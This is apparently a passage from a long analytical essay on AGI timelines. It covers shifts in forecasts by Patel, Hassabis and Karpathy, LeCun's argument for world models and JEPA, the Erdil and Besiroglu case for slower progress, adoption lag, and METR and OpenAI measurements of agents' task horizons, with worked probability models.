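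The claim that AI still lacks a few key abilities is hard to disprove if the list of those abilities grows every time AI gains one. Revenue is a fairer test, but it does not clearly support his view. The leading company's revenue has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate a gap of four orders of magnitude would close in four years. At sixfold growth, it would take about five years.

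Patel's other reply was that AI companies were acting as if their models could not learn on the job. They were paying for elaborate practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be a waste if the models were about to learn these skills on their own. He granted that teaching common tools once is efficient, but thought this left out the skills specific to each company. He also cited Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to match the gain from one GPT generation. Progress on benchmarks has sped up since then, so either that estimate was too pessimistic or companies found improvements elsewhere.

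### What changed during 2026

| Person | What the forecast describes | Forecast in late 2025 | Position by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AI that matches people at virtually all mental tasks | About 2030 | 2029 or 2030 |
| Patel | In 2025, AI that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs; in 2026, AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 10 to 20 years | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
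| Karpathy | Agents that work like a hired employee | About 10 years | Coding agents work; his new view gives no AGI date |
| Sutskever | AI that learns as people do and so becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years, or 2030 to 2045 | The November 2025 range |

Hassabis gave his 2029 or 2030 forecast in May 2026, after Google's developer conference, NDTV reports. Karpathy has changed his mind since predicting a decade of work. According to The Decoder, he now says that coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, only two months after that prediction. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that Karpathy went from calling agents "slop" to calling them "alien tools". In one example from The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, an agent took 30 minutes to build a video-analysis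 dashboard that would have taken Karpathy a weekend three months earlier.

He credits better models that stay on task for longer, not a new kind of system. For coding at least, this supports the objection that scale and training supply the abilities that seem to be missing. It is weaker evidence about continual learning, which he had also found lacking, because an agent can finish a weekend project without remembering the previous one.

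Patel (2026) changed his forecast most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. By 2030, and plausibly in 2027, he expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

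Patel (2026), however, still holds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, but it cannot work as his video editor. He has given up his answer to Kokotajlo. In December 2025 he thought it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give AI that ability.

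Patel changed his mind after AI solved famous mathematics problems by searching persistently and connecting known ideas, even though it still showed little sign of inventing new fields. He thinks this kind of work is worth more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want any recipe that measurably trains a better model. For example, he thinks researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier by combining ideas they already had. He expects one year of automated research to bring as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and human-like learning to come with it.

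One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game. Patel answered that good measures exist, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, which tests the ability he thinks is missing. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, is more doubtful. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering large GPU clusters within a few years, which will make experiments much easier but will not make the models "dramatically different in nature". If Lambert is right, automation will speed up the search for the missing abilities but may not find them.

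### From a number of breakthroughs to a date

Hassabis's "one or two" is a count, and turning it into a date takes two further assumptions: how long each breakthrough takes, and whether researchers can work on them at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that each breakthrough has a median wait of 4 years and the same chance of arriving every year, about 16%. The chance that a given one has arrived after t years is

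P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/4)

If researchers can pursue k breakthroughs at once, and progress on each is independent of the others, the chance that all have arrived by time t is P(t)^k, where P(t) is the chance that a given one has. AGI then can't arrive before the last of them.

If work on the second cannot start until the first is done, the waits add up. With λ = ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 0.173 a year, the chance that two have arrived in sequence is

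1 − 2^(−t/4) × (1 + λt)

For three in sequence, the bracket gains a further term, (λt)² ÷ 2.

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within 4 years | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 4 years | 13 years |
| Two at once | 25% | 7.1 years | 17 years |
| Three at once | 13% | 9.1 years | 19 years |
| Two in sequence | 15% | 9.7 years | 22 years |
| Three in sequence | 3% | 15.4 years | 31 years |

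If two breakthroughs must come in sequence and each has a median wait of 4 years, the median wait for both is 9.7 years rather than 8, because medians of skewed distributions cannot simply be added, as averages can. The average wait is 5.8 years for one breakthrough and 11.5 years for two.

All five rows use the same estimate of how hard a single breakthrough is, yet their medians differ almost fourfold. Two forecasters who agree completely about continual learning could still have medians eleven years apart if one thinks it is the last obstacle and the other thinks two more remain after it.

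Someone unsure how many breakthroughs are needed can average the curves. If one and two are equally likely, the median wait is 5.6 years when researchers can pursue both at once and 6.6 years when they cannot. Hassabis's date of 2030 was about four years away when he gave it in May 2026. If that date is a median, it would fit one breakthrough with a median wait of four years, two pursued at once with median waits of about 2.3 years each, or two in sequence with median waits of about 1.7 years each.

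The weakest part of the example is its assumption of a constant rate. If AI doubles the pace of research from the third year on, the median falls from 7.1 years to 4.5 for two at once, and from 15.4 to 8.7 for three in sequence. But research could also slow. In a 2025 essay, Patel expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, because companies could not keep increasing training compute more than fourfold a year, as they had been doing. If the pace halves after four years, the medians rise to about 10 and 27 years.

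Breakthroughs also arrive gradually. Patel expected continual learning to start as a weak early version and become human-like years later, and he regards it as closely tied to data efficiency. If one advance solved both, two items on the list would become one, and the median in the example would drop from 7.1 years to 4. If researchers could see a third obstacle only after solving the other two, the median would rise from 7.1 years to about 12.7.

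## LeCun's case for a different kind of AI system

Hassabis, Patel and Sutskever each named abilities that researchers would have to add to today's language models. Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point. On The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (December 2025), he said the usual plans for reaching superintelligence are "just never going to work." He listed those plans as more training, more synthetic data, thousands of human teachers and new kinds of reinforcement learning.

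LeCun helped create the technology he criticises. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning. In November 2025, after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence), has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

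LeCun set out his objections at length in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that intelligent beings understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason and plan, and that language models do none of these or do them only "in a very primitive way". Someone who believes in scaling could accept this and reply that primitive abilities improve with training, so LeCun has to show that the method itself is the obstacle for each of the four.

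### Understanding the physical world

LeCun thinks text contains too little information about how the world works. In 2024 he put a large model's training text at 10¹³ tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second:

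16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 MB ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

On those figures, the child has taken in fifty times as much data as the model. But 20 megabytes a second is probably too high. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes that checks his numbers, found an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second, which lowers the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. Text collections had also grown, and one of 30 trillion tokens comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so the two totals are within a factor of two. According to The Decoder, LeCun has made this weaker claim himself, telling an audience that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as the largest models have read. He was still using the comparison in July 2026.

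Counting bytes is a crude way to compare text with video. Lex Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may be worth far more than a byte of video. LeCun agreed, but said this makes text harder to learn from. A system that learns by prediction needs redundancy, meaning patterns that recur often enough to discover, and video has much more of it than text. People blind from birth are a harder case for his argument, since they grow up as intelligent as anyone else without visual data. He could reply that touch has a similar bandwidth, as he mentioned in the same interview.

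Even if the numbers are right, they show only that text is a small part of the available data. AI companies can also train on video, and 16,000 hours is a small collection by their standards. LeCun's favourite example, learning to drive, suggests that the problem is how machines learn from data and not how much they have. Two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and Musk has "billions of hours of training data". One reader retorted that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training, which is close to LeCun's own view that people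 learn how the world works in those years. Another reader made the better objection that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers.

LeCun's case depends on his claim that the way language models learn does not work for video. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. Even a tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of the detail is also unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, a viewer can guess that there will be a wall, but not what the painting on it looks like. Companies have tried cutting frames into small squares and treating each square as a token, but in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published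 conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says this "doesn't work that well".

This argument is strongest for robots and weakest for office work. LeCun says that language models can work by predicting words because people have already removed most of the unpredictable detail when they put things into language. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman accepts that world models matter for robotics but thinks the data clearly support further scaling, and he cites a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved. How much LeCun's objection affects a forecast therefore depends on the milestone. The Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car, so the objection bears directly on its date. LEAP's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, and how much of the knowledge behind them comes from handling objects is an open question.

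### Persistent memory

LeCun says less about memory than about the other three requirements. He uses the word to mean the ability to store things and retrieve them later. According to Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, he complained in 2024 that companies were selling "memory" and "thinking" features that were neither. Patel's complaint that models forget what they learned on the job is a more developed version of the same objection. LeCun's alternative helps least with memory, because his design is mainly a way of learning to predict, and a system built on it would still need somewhere to store its experience.

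### Reasoning, and errors that add up

In 2024 LeCun argued that language models cannot really reason. His main evidence was that they do a fixed amount of computation for each token, so an easy question and an impossible one get the same amount if the answers are equally long, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. He expected future systems to think before answering, but to have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of language models.

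About six months later, OpenAI's o1 did think before answering. It spends more computation on harder questions by producing more tokens, and it is still a language model that predicts one token at a time. LeCun was right that such systems would come soon, but they didn't have to be as different from existing language models as he expected.

His objection in *Learning Abstractions* is narrower. Some systems have a language model produce many candidate answers and a second network rate them and pick the best. He calls these "no longer pure LLMs", and their search "very primitive" because it goes through strings of words. He thinks people search among abstract ideas and put the result into words afterwards. This may well be more efficient, but calling a method inefficient is a much weaker objection than saying it can't work, and a company with enough compute can tolerate a lot of inefficiency.

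LeCun's best-known mathematical argument is that errors compound. Each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course, and if the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The software company Lokad gives the same formula on its blog and explains that, however small e is, the chance of an answer staying on course falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for one of 10,000 tokens.

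LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong notices and corrects itself with probability c at each token. The chance of being on course after n tokens is then

c/(e + c) + e/(e + c) × (1 − e − c)ⁿ

As n grows, the last term approaches zero and the chance approaches c/(e + c). The next table keeps the error rate at one in a thousand and sets c at one in a hundred. Both numbers are invented.

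| Length of answer | On course, no recovery | On course, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 91% |

Every step of a proof or a program has to be right, but an outside checker can catch errors. If a computer checks the work every 100 tokens and the model rewrites any piece that fails, each piece passes about 90% of the time, and producing 10,000 correct tokens takes only about 11% more writing than it would without errors. If the model instead started again from the beginning after each failure, it would need about 22,000 attempts on average.

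The Riemann proof is an extreme case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed with several checkers that all the steps were valid. A writer who never corrected anything would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing a proof that long without an error.

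The argument still has some force when work is hard to check and the model can't detect its own mistakes. The value of c in the formula is then close to zero, and long pieces of work go wrong much as LeCun says. METR's finding that models do worse on work that needs judgment is consistent with this. But how often models detect their own mistakes has to be measured, and it can improve with training, so we can't conclude from the formula that language models will fail at every scale.

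### Planning a trip to Paris

LeCun's usual example of planning is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The highest level has two steps, going to the airport and catching a plane. Going to the airport means getting to the street and hailing a taxi. Getting to the street means taking the lift, which requires standing up and opening the door. The lowest level consists of muscle movements that last milliseconds.

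Nobody could plan the whole twelve-hour trip millisecond by millisecond, because there are 43 million of them and the traveller doesn't know in advance how long the taxi will take or who will be standing in the lift. People make a rough plan, fill in the details of only the next part, and revise as they go. This is called hierarchical planning, and LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train an AI to find the right levels of detail for itself.

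He conceded that language models can produce the upper levels of the plan, as far down as words can describe the steps, if their training included similar plans. He said they would fail in unfamiliar situations because they can only reuse what they have seen. But he also admitted that most people learn their plans from others, and that someone who had never heard of aeroplanes probably couldn't work out how to get to Paris either.

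On this account, language models lack the bottom of the hierarchy, which a robot needs. An accountant's work also has levels, from finishing the annual accounts down to checking one invoice, but the smallest action is typing a figure or a sentence, which a language model can already do. The harder question for office work is whether a model can keep a plan coherent over weeks and change it sensibly when circumstances change, and LeCun's example doesn't settle that.

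### Prediction without the details

LeCun's alternative starts from a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. He argues that most of what a camera records is unpredictable, so the model shouldn't try to predict it. A self-driving car doesn't need to know how each leaf on a roadside tree will move, only that there is a tree with moving leaves. Physicists do the same when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking the position of each molecule.

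He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder E, a neural network that turns an observation x into a shorter abstract description, and a predictor P that works only on these descriptions. In the version with actions, developers train the two together to make the following difference as small as possible:

difference between P(E(x now), action) and E(x next)

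JEPA only has to predict a description of x next, whereas a language model or a video generator would have to reproduce x next in full. JEPA's encoder can therefore learn to leave out details that JEPA can't predict.

This creates a problem that LeCun calls collapse. If the encoder gives every input the same description, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. One remedy, which he wrote about in 1993, is to also train the system on pairs of different images and push their descriptions apart. Newer methods don't need such pairs. In some, one copy of the encoder processes an image, another processes a damaged version of it, and developers train only the second copy.

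Once a system has a world model, it can plan without further training. For example, a robot could plan how to move a bottle to the left side of a table.

1. The encoder turns the camera's view into a description of the present state.
2. The system considers a sequence of actions, and the predictor works out the state that would follow each of them.
3. A cost function gives the final predicted state a number, here the distance between the bottle and its target.
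4. The system adjusts the actions and repeats the prediction until it finds the sequence with the lowest cost.
5. The robot starts to act, looks again, and replans if the world has not behaved as predicted.

Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it to plan rocket trajectories since the early 1960s. They wrote the equations of motion by hand, whereas LeCun wants a machine to learn an equivalent model from observation.

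To plan the trip to Paris, LeCun would stack several such models. The top one makes long-range predictions with little detail and is used to plan steps that minimize the distance to Paris. The first of these steps, reaching the airport, becomes the objective for the model below, and so on down to muscle movements.

The stack also deals with a weakness that LeCun's design shares with language models. A world model feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors add up, and he says detailed predictions get harder the further ahead they reach. With five levels of ten steps each, a system could cover 100,000 of the smallest steps without any level having to look more than ten steps ahead.

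The cost function is easy to write for a bottle but very hard to write for good legal advice or a useful experiment. When Manyika raised this problem for science, where people often explore without a goal, LeCun answered that a system could learn to predict how reliable its own predictions are, then try the actions it is least sure about. He compared this to babies throwing toys from a high chair to see whether they all fall. This plausibly explains curiosity, but it doesn't give the system a way to measure good legal advice. Companies that train language models on work without checkable answers have the same problem, so LeCun's approach has no clear advantage here.

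### Results so far

LeCun's group at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn from images and video by reconstruction, and he describes the results as a complete failure. In one kind of test, researchers removed patches from images and trained a large network to fill them in. When they then used what it had learned to recognise objects, it did much worse than the same network trained on labelled images. Since the network was the same, the training task had to be at fault. Versions that predicted descriptions instead of reconstructing images worked well, he said.

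The group then applied the idea to video in a system called V-JEPA. They hid the same region of the picture in every frame of a clip, typically 16 frames long, and trained the system to predict the description of the complete clip. A simple classifier given these descriptions could name the action in the clip with what LeCun called "pretty good accuracy". Early results also suggested that the system could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or changing shape. This is evidence that it had learned some physics by watching, though that is far from being able to plan a trip or even clear a table.

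His newest experiment, published with Randall Balestriero on 29 October 2026, directly compares a small model with a language model. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports that the small model, trained on suitable data, formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it supports his claim that size is a poor substitute for the right data and method. It doesn't show that the small model could do the other things language models do, which are what most AGI forecasts concern. Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 as mixed news for him, because they supported the theory behind JEPA but found current models still brittle.

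The hierarchical stack is further off. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun describes it as something researchers would need, and he says AI in general still requires "a few conceptual breakthroughs". AMI Labs has enough money for a serious attempt, though its funding is tiny compared with what the language-model companies spend. According to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026), LeCun thinks those companies can't follow him because each fears falling behind the others if it leaves the dominant approach.

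### His dates

LeCun avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, not general. He refers instead to human-level AI, meaning AI with all the abilities people have, including physical ones. The Decoder reported that, while still at Meta, he expected it "clearly not in the next 5 years". In October 2024 he said it would probably take many years, if not a decade.

A decade from then is 2034, four years earlier than Ord's median for transformative AI and more than twenty years earlier than the overall median implied by LEAP's experts. LeCun's reputation as the leading sceptic comes mainly from what he says about language models. His date alone would put him among the more optimistic forecasters in those surveys.

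He has sounded more cautious since. At a summit in India in early 2026, he was asked when superintelligence, a higher bar than human-level AI, would arrive. He answered "Possibly not in mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), apparently meaning his lifetime; he is in his sixties. In his April lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. He thought it would almost certainly be harder than expected, because in 70 years of AI it always had been.

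LeCun gives no percentages, but he describes a skewed distribution, with little chance before 2031 and a long tail of later dates. In September 2026, at Sciences Po in Paris, he said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge one day but not in the next three years, Alliancy reports. That conflicts with the AI Futures Project's November forecast but is almost compatible with Hassabis's 2029 or 2030.

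LeCun differs most sharply from Kokotajlo and Patel on how much language models could help find the missing ideas. Patel now expects automated researchers to discover human-like learning even though they lack it themselves. The same reasoning would apply to world models. If a language model helped invent a better JEPA, that would bring LeCun's date forward without refuting anything he has said about language models. He expects much less help of this kind. In *Learning Abstractions* he compares scientists and AI to a PhD supervisor and a student, and thinks that for a long time people will choose the problems while AI works as "a staff of diligent research assistants".

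## The case that real work and limited resources will slow progress

Some forecasters who expect AGI to take decades don't share LeCun's view that language models are the wrong starting point. They argue that jobs are harder to automate than tests suggest, and that companies will run short of the compute, money and data behind recent progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as compute, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time needed to build factories. If both kinds of limit are serious, AI improves a little and automates a little more of the economy, and the extra output allows another small improvement, in a cycle that lasts decades.

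### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil ran Epoch AI with Tamay Besiroglu before the two founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In spring 2025, Erdil gave Patel a date of 2045 for AI that can do "literally everything" people do remotely. Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier.

Besiroglu used the compute behind past advances to estimate how much future ones might need. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system. In that time he counted about three big new abilities (playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with coding), or roughly one for every three orders of magnitude. He thought AI might still need to stay coherent over very long tasks, act autonomously, and understand images and other media as people do. At the same rate, those three abilities would take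 nine more orders of magnitude, but he expected room for only three or four before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output.

The count is loose, since someone who treats reasoning and coding as separate abilities gets a lower figure for each. Patel also objected that reasoning had needed only a small amount of extra training. Besiroglu answered that so little was enough only because companies had already built huge models, gathered trillions of words and learned to run the models quickly. He expects autonomy to take years of supporting work and then to look just as simple in hindsight.

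Erdil added that people misjudge what jobs consist of. Travel agents book flights, but this takes up little of their time, so an AI that books flights doesn't replace them. He also pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it got stuck there for 48 hours.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimated the date from revenue. He put the world's yearly wages for work that people can do remotely at about $20 trillion, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, because revenue growth this fast usually does. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but has doubled at most twice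 since, after inflation.

A small slowdown in growth can greatly lengthen the time it takes to reach a target. Suppose the target is seven doublings away and the first takes a year. If growth doesn't slow, reaching the target takes 7 years. If the growth rate falls by 15% with each doubling, it takes 12 years, and if the rate falls by 30%, as Erdil assumes, it takes 26. He put the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at about 30%, with a median of about twenty years.

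He also expects AI to need at least as much compute as the people it replaces, because it still learns less efficiently than they do. Its speed advantage also shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that an AI agent did in 2025. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all of them together perform about 10²⁵. He calculated that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year would buy ten times that much compute.

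Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined speed of about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2024. All human brains combined are about 2,000 times faster, a gap of eleven doublings. At one doubling every nine months, the recent pace of growth in chip sales, chips would catch up in early 2033. Erdil's date therefore depends on chip growth slowing well before then. The gap also matters less to anyone who thinks AI only has to automate AI research, which employs thousands of people, not billions. But Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. In 2025 he gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold speed-up in AI algorithms within ten years without much more compute.

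His views have moved since. In April 2026, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* still listed his and Besiroglu's dates as the latest of the fifteen forecasts it tracked, though everyone on the list who had revised a date since January had moved it earlier. By November Erdil's median was 2040, and he expected that in 2027 AI would pass a test Besiroglu had set two years before, which was to finish a new Steam game with no guides to learn from. Besiroglu had said this would change his mind substantially. Revenue growth has also not slowed as Erdil expected. The leading AI company's revenue has recently been rising about tenfold a year.

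Erdil's median date for American economic growth above 5% a year is much later, at 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

### The lag between ability and use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with what happens after AI becomes capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed society. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it.

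Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction separates inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products and change how they work. In a software example from Narayanan's slides, the invention is the language model, the product is a code editor built on it, and early adoption is people making simple apps for themselves. Organisations still have to adapt after that. Each stage has its own pace, and better models mainly speed up the first. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what AI can do, because institutions and regulators limit the pace. They also think benchmarks measure progress in methods but predict economic effects poorly.

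This affects milestones that depend on use, such as transformative AI, but it gives no reason to expect AGI later under definitions based on ability, such as the AI Futures Project's. LEAP's definition is in between, since it requires a product to be on sale but doesn't require anyone to buy it.

The argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and power stations and weakest for AI companies, which can adopt their own tools without asking a regulator. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), AI agents' working time per OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October 2026. If only AI research has to speed up before AGI can arrive, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects of AGI more than AGI itself.

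Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on AI models being weak. When interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5, which disappointed many people, they wrote on their site, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone persuaded by one product had probably misunderstood the thesis. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stressed that the essay never called AI unimportant. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argued against the essay with evidence from the year since its publication, and attributed the essay's popularity to people wanting it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't affect how long hospitals take to change.

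### What METR's trend covers

Most arguments about whether AI can do real work start from METR's time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of successive models, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds the horizon of a later model.

| Model | Length of task it completes half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | – |
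| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, measured by May 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the figure is now higher because METR has changed its set of tasks. The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and about every three and a half months from o1 onwards. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author, like Kokotajlo in December 2025, expected limits on reinforcement learning to slow this growth soon.

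The trend depends on which tasks METR uses. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new set of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises annual growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. The new set also has few tasks at the top of the scale, with only five of the 228 taking a person 16 hours or more.

METR measures how long tasks take people by using skilled contractors who are new to the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that would take an outsider two hours. An employee who already knows the code might finish the same work much faster.

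The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. A computer scores every task, nobody has to work with or against anyone else, and few tasks involve tight resources or punish mistakes. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Witkin concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because a rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours is a real improvement, but the graph doesn't show how quickly AI is improving at ordinary work.

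### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses data that Google and OpenAI published in autumn 2026 to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend with a general capability score gives estimates of roughly 6 and 9 hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for failures in the agents' tools. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

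OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. An AI system went through researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each had succeeded, and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. A person stepped in to help the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

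In its November update, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own. The last two columns show the horizons from fitting a curve like METR's to the two published figures for each month. The fit uses the geometric midpoint of each range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
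| March | 23% | 13% | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | About 2¼ hours | About 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. Agents appear to have improved a lot on long tasks but much less at completing short ones with high reliability. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, a little slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. Naam's comparison uses the 80% level, where the gap is widest. At 50%, OpenAI's horizon in October was about a seventh of what METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

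Reliability on short tasks may be low because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Shortening a task doesn't help much if agents are bad at that kind of work. Impossible requests also matter most when the reliability target is high. If one request in ten can't succeed, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

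Part of Naam's 33-fold gap comes from whose time the two sources measure. He notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's outsiders. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee, this difference would explain up to a factor of 10, leaving a factor of at least 3.3 for messiness and everything else.

Studies outside AI companies also find slower and broader gains than METR does. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers rate AI's output on text-based tasks from real jobs. AI's success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. AI does worse on whole projects, failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects according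 to findings cited in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026).

### Whether the gap is constant or growing

One reply to Naam is that the tasks have changed. OpenAI found that its staff gave agents more high-level and long-running work as 2026 went on. Agents could be improving at every fixed task while their average barely rises, because each new model gets vaguer requests. But the mix could also have shifted toward work that suits agents. OpenAI warns that part of the measured improvement may come from what researchers choose to delegate, and they have surely learned which jobs agents do well. Results for a fixed set of real tasks would settle the question, but neither company has published any.

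Naam himself raises another reply, that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and a 41-fold gap is slightly more. At three months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 15 months. At seven months, METR's older estimate, it would trail by about three years. Moving a forecast from 2028 to 2030 would be a big change for a government, but it wouldn't support Erdil's date.

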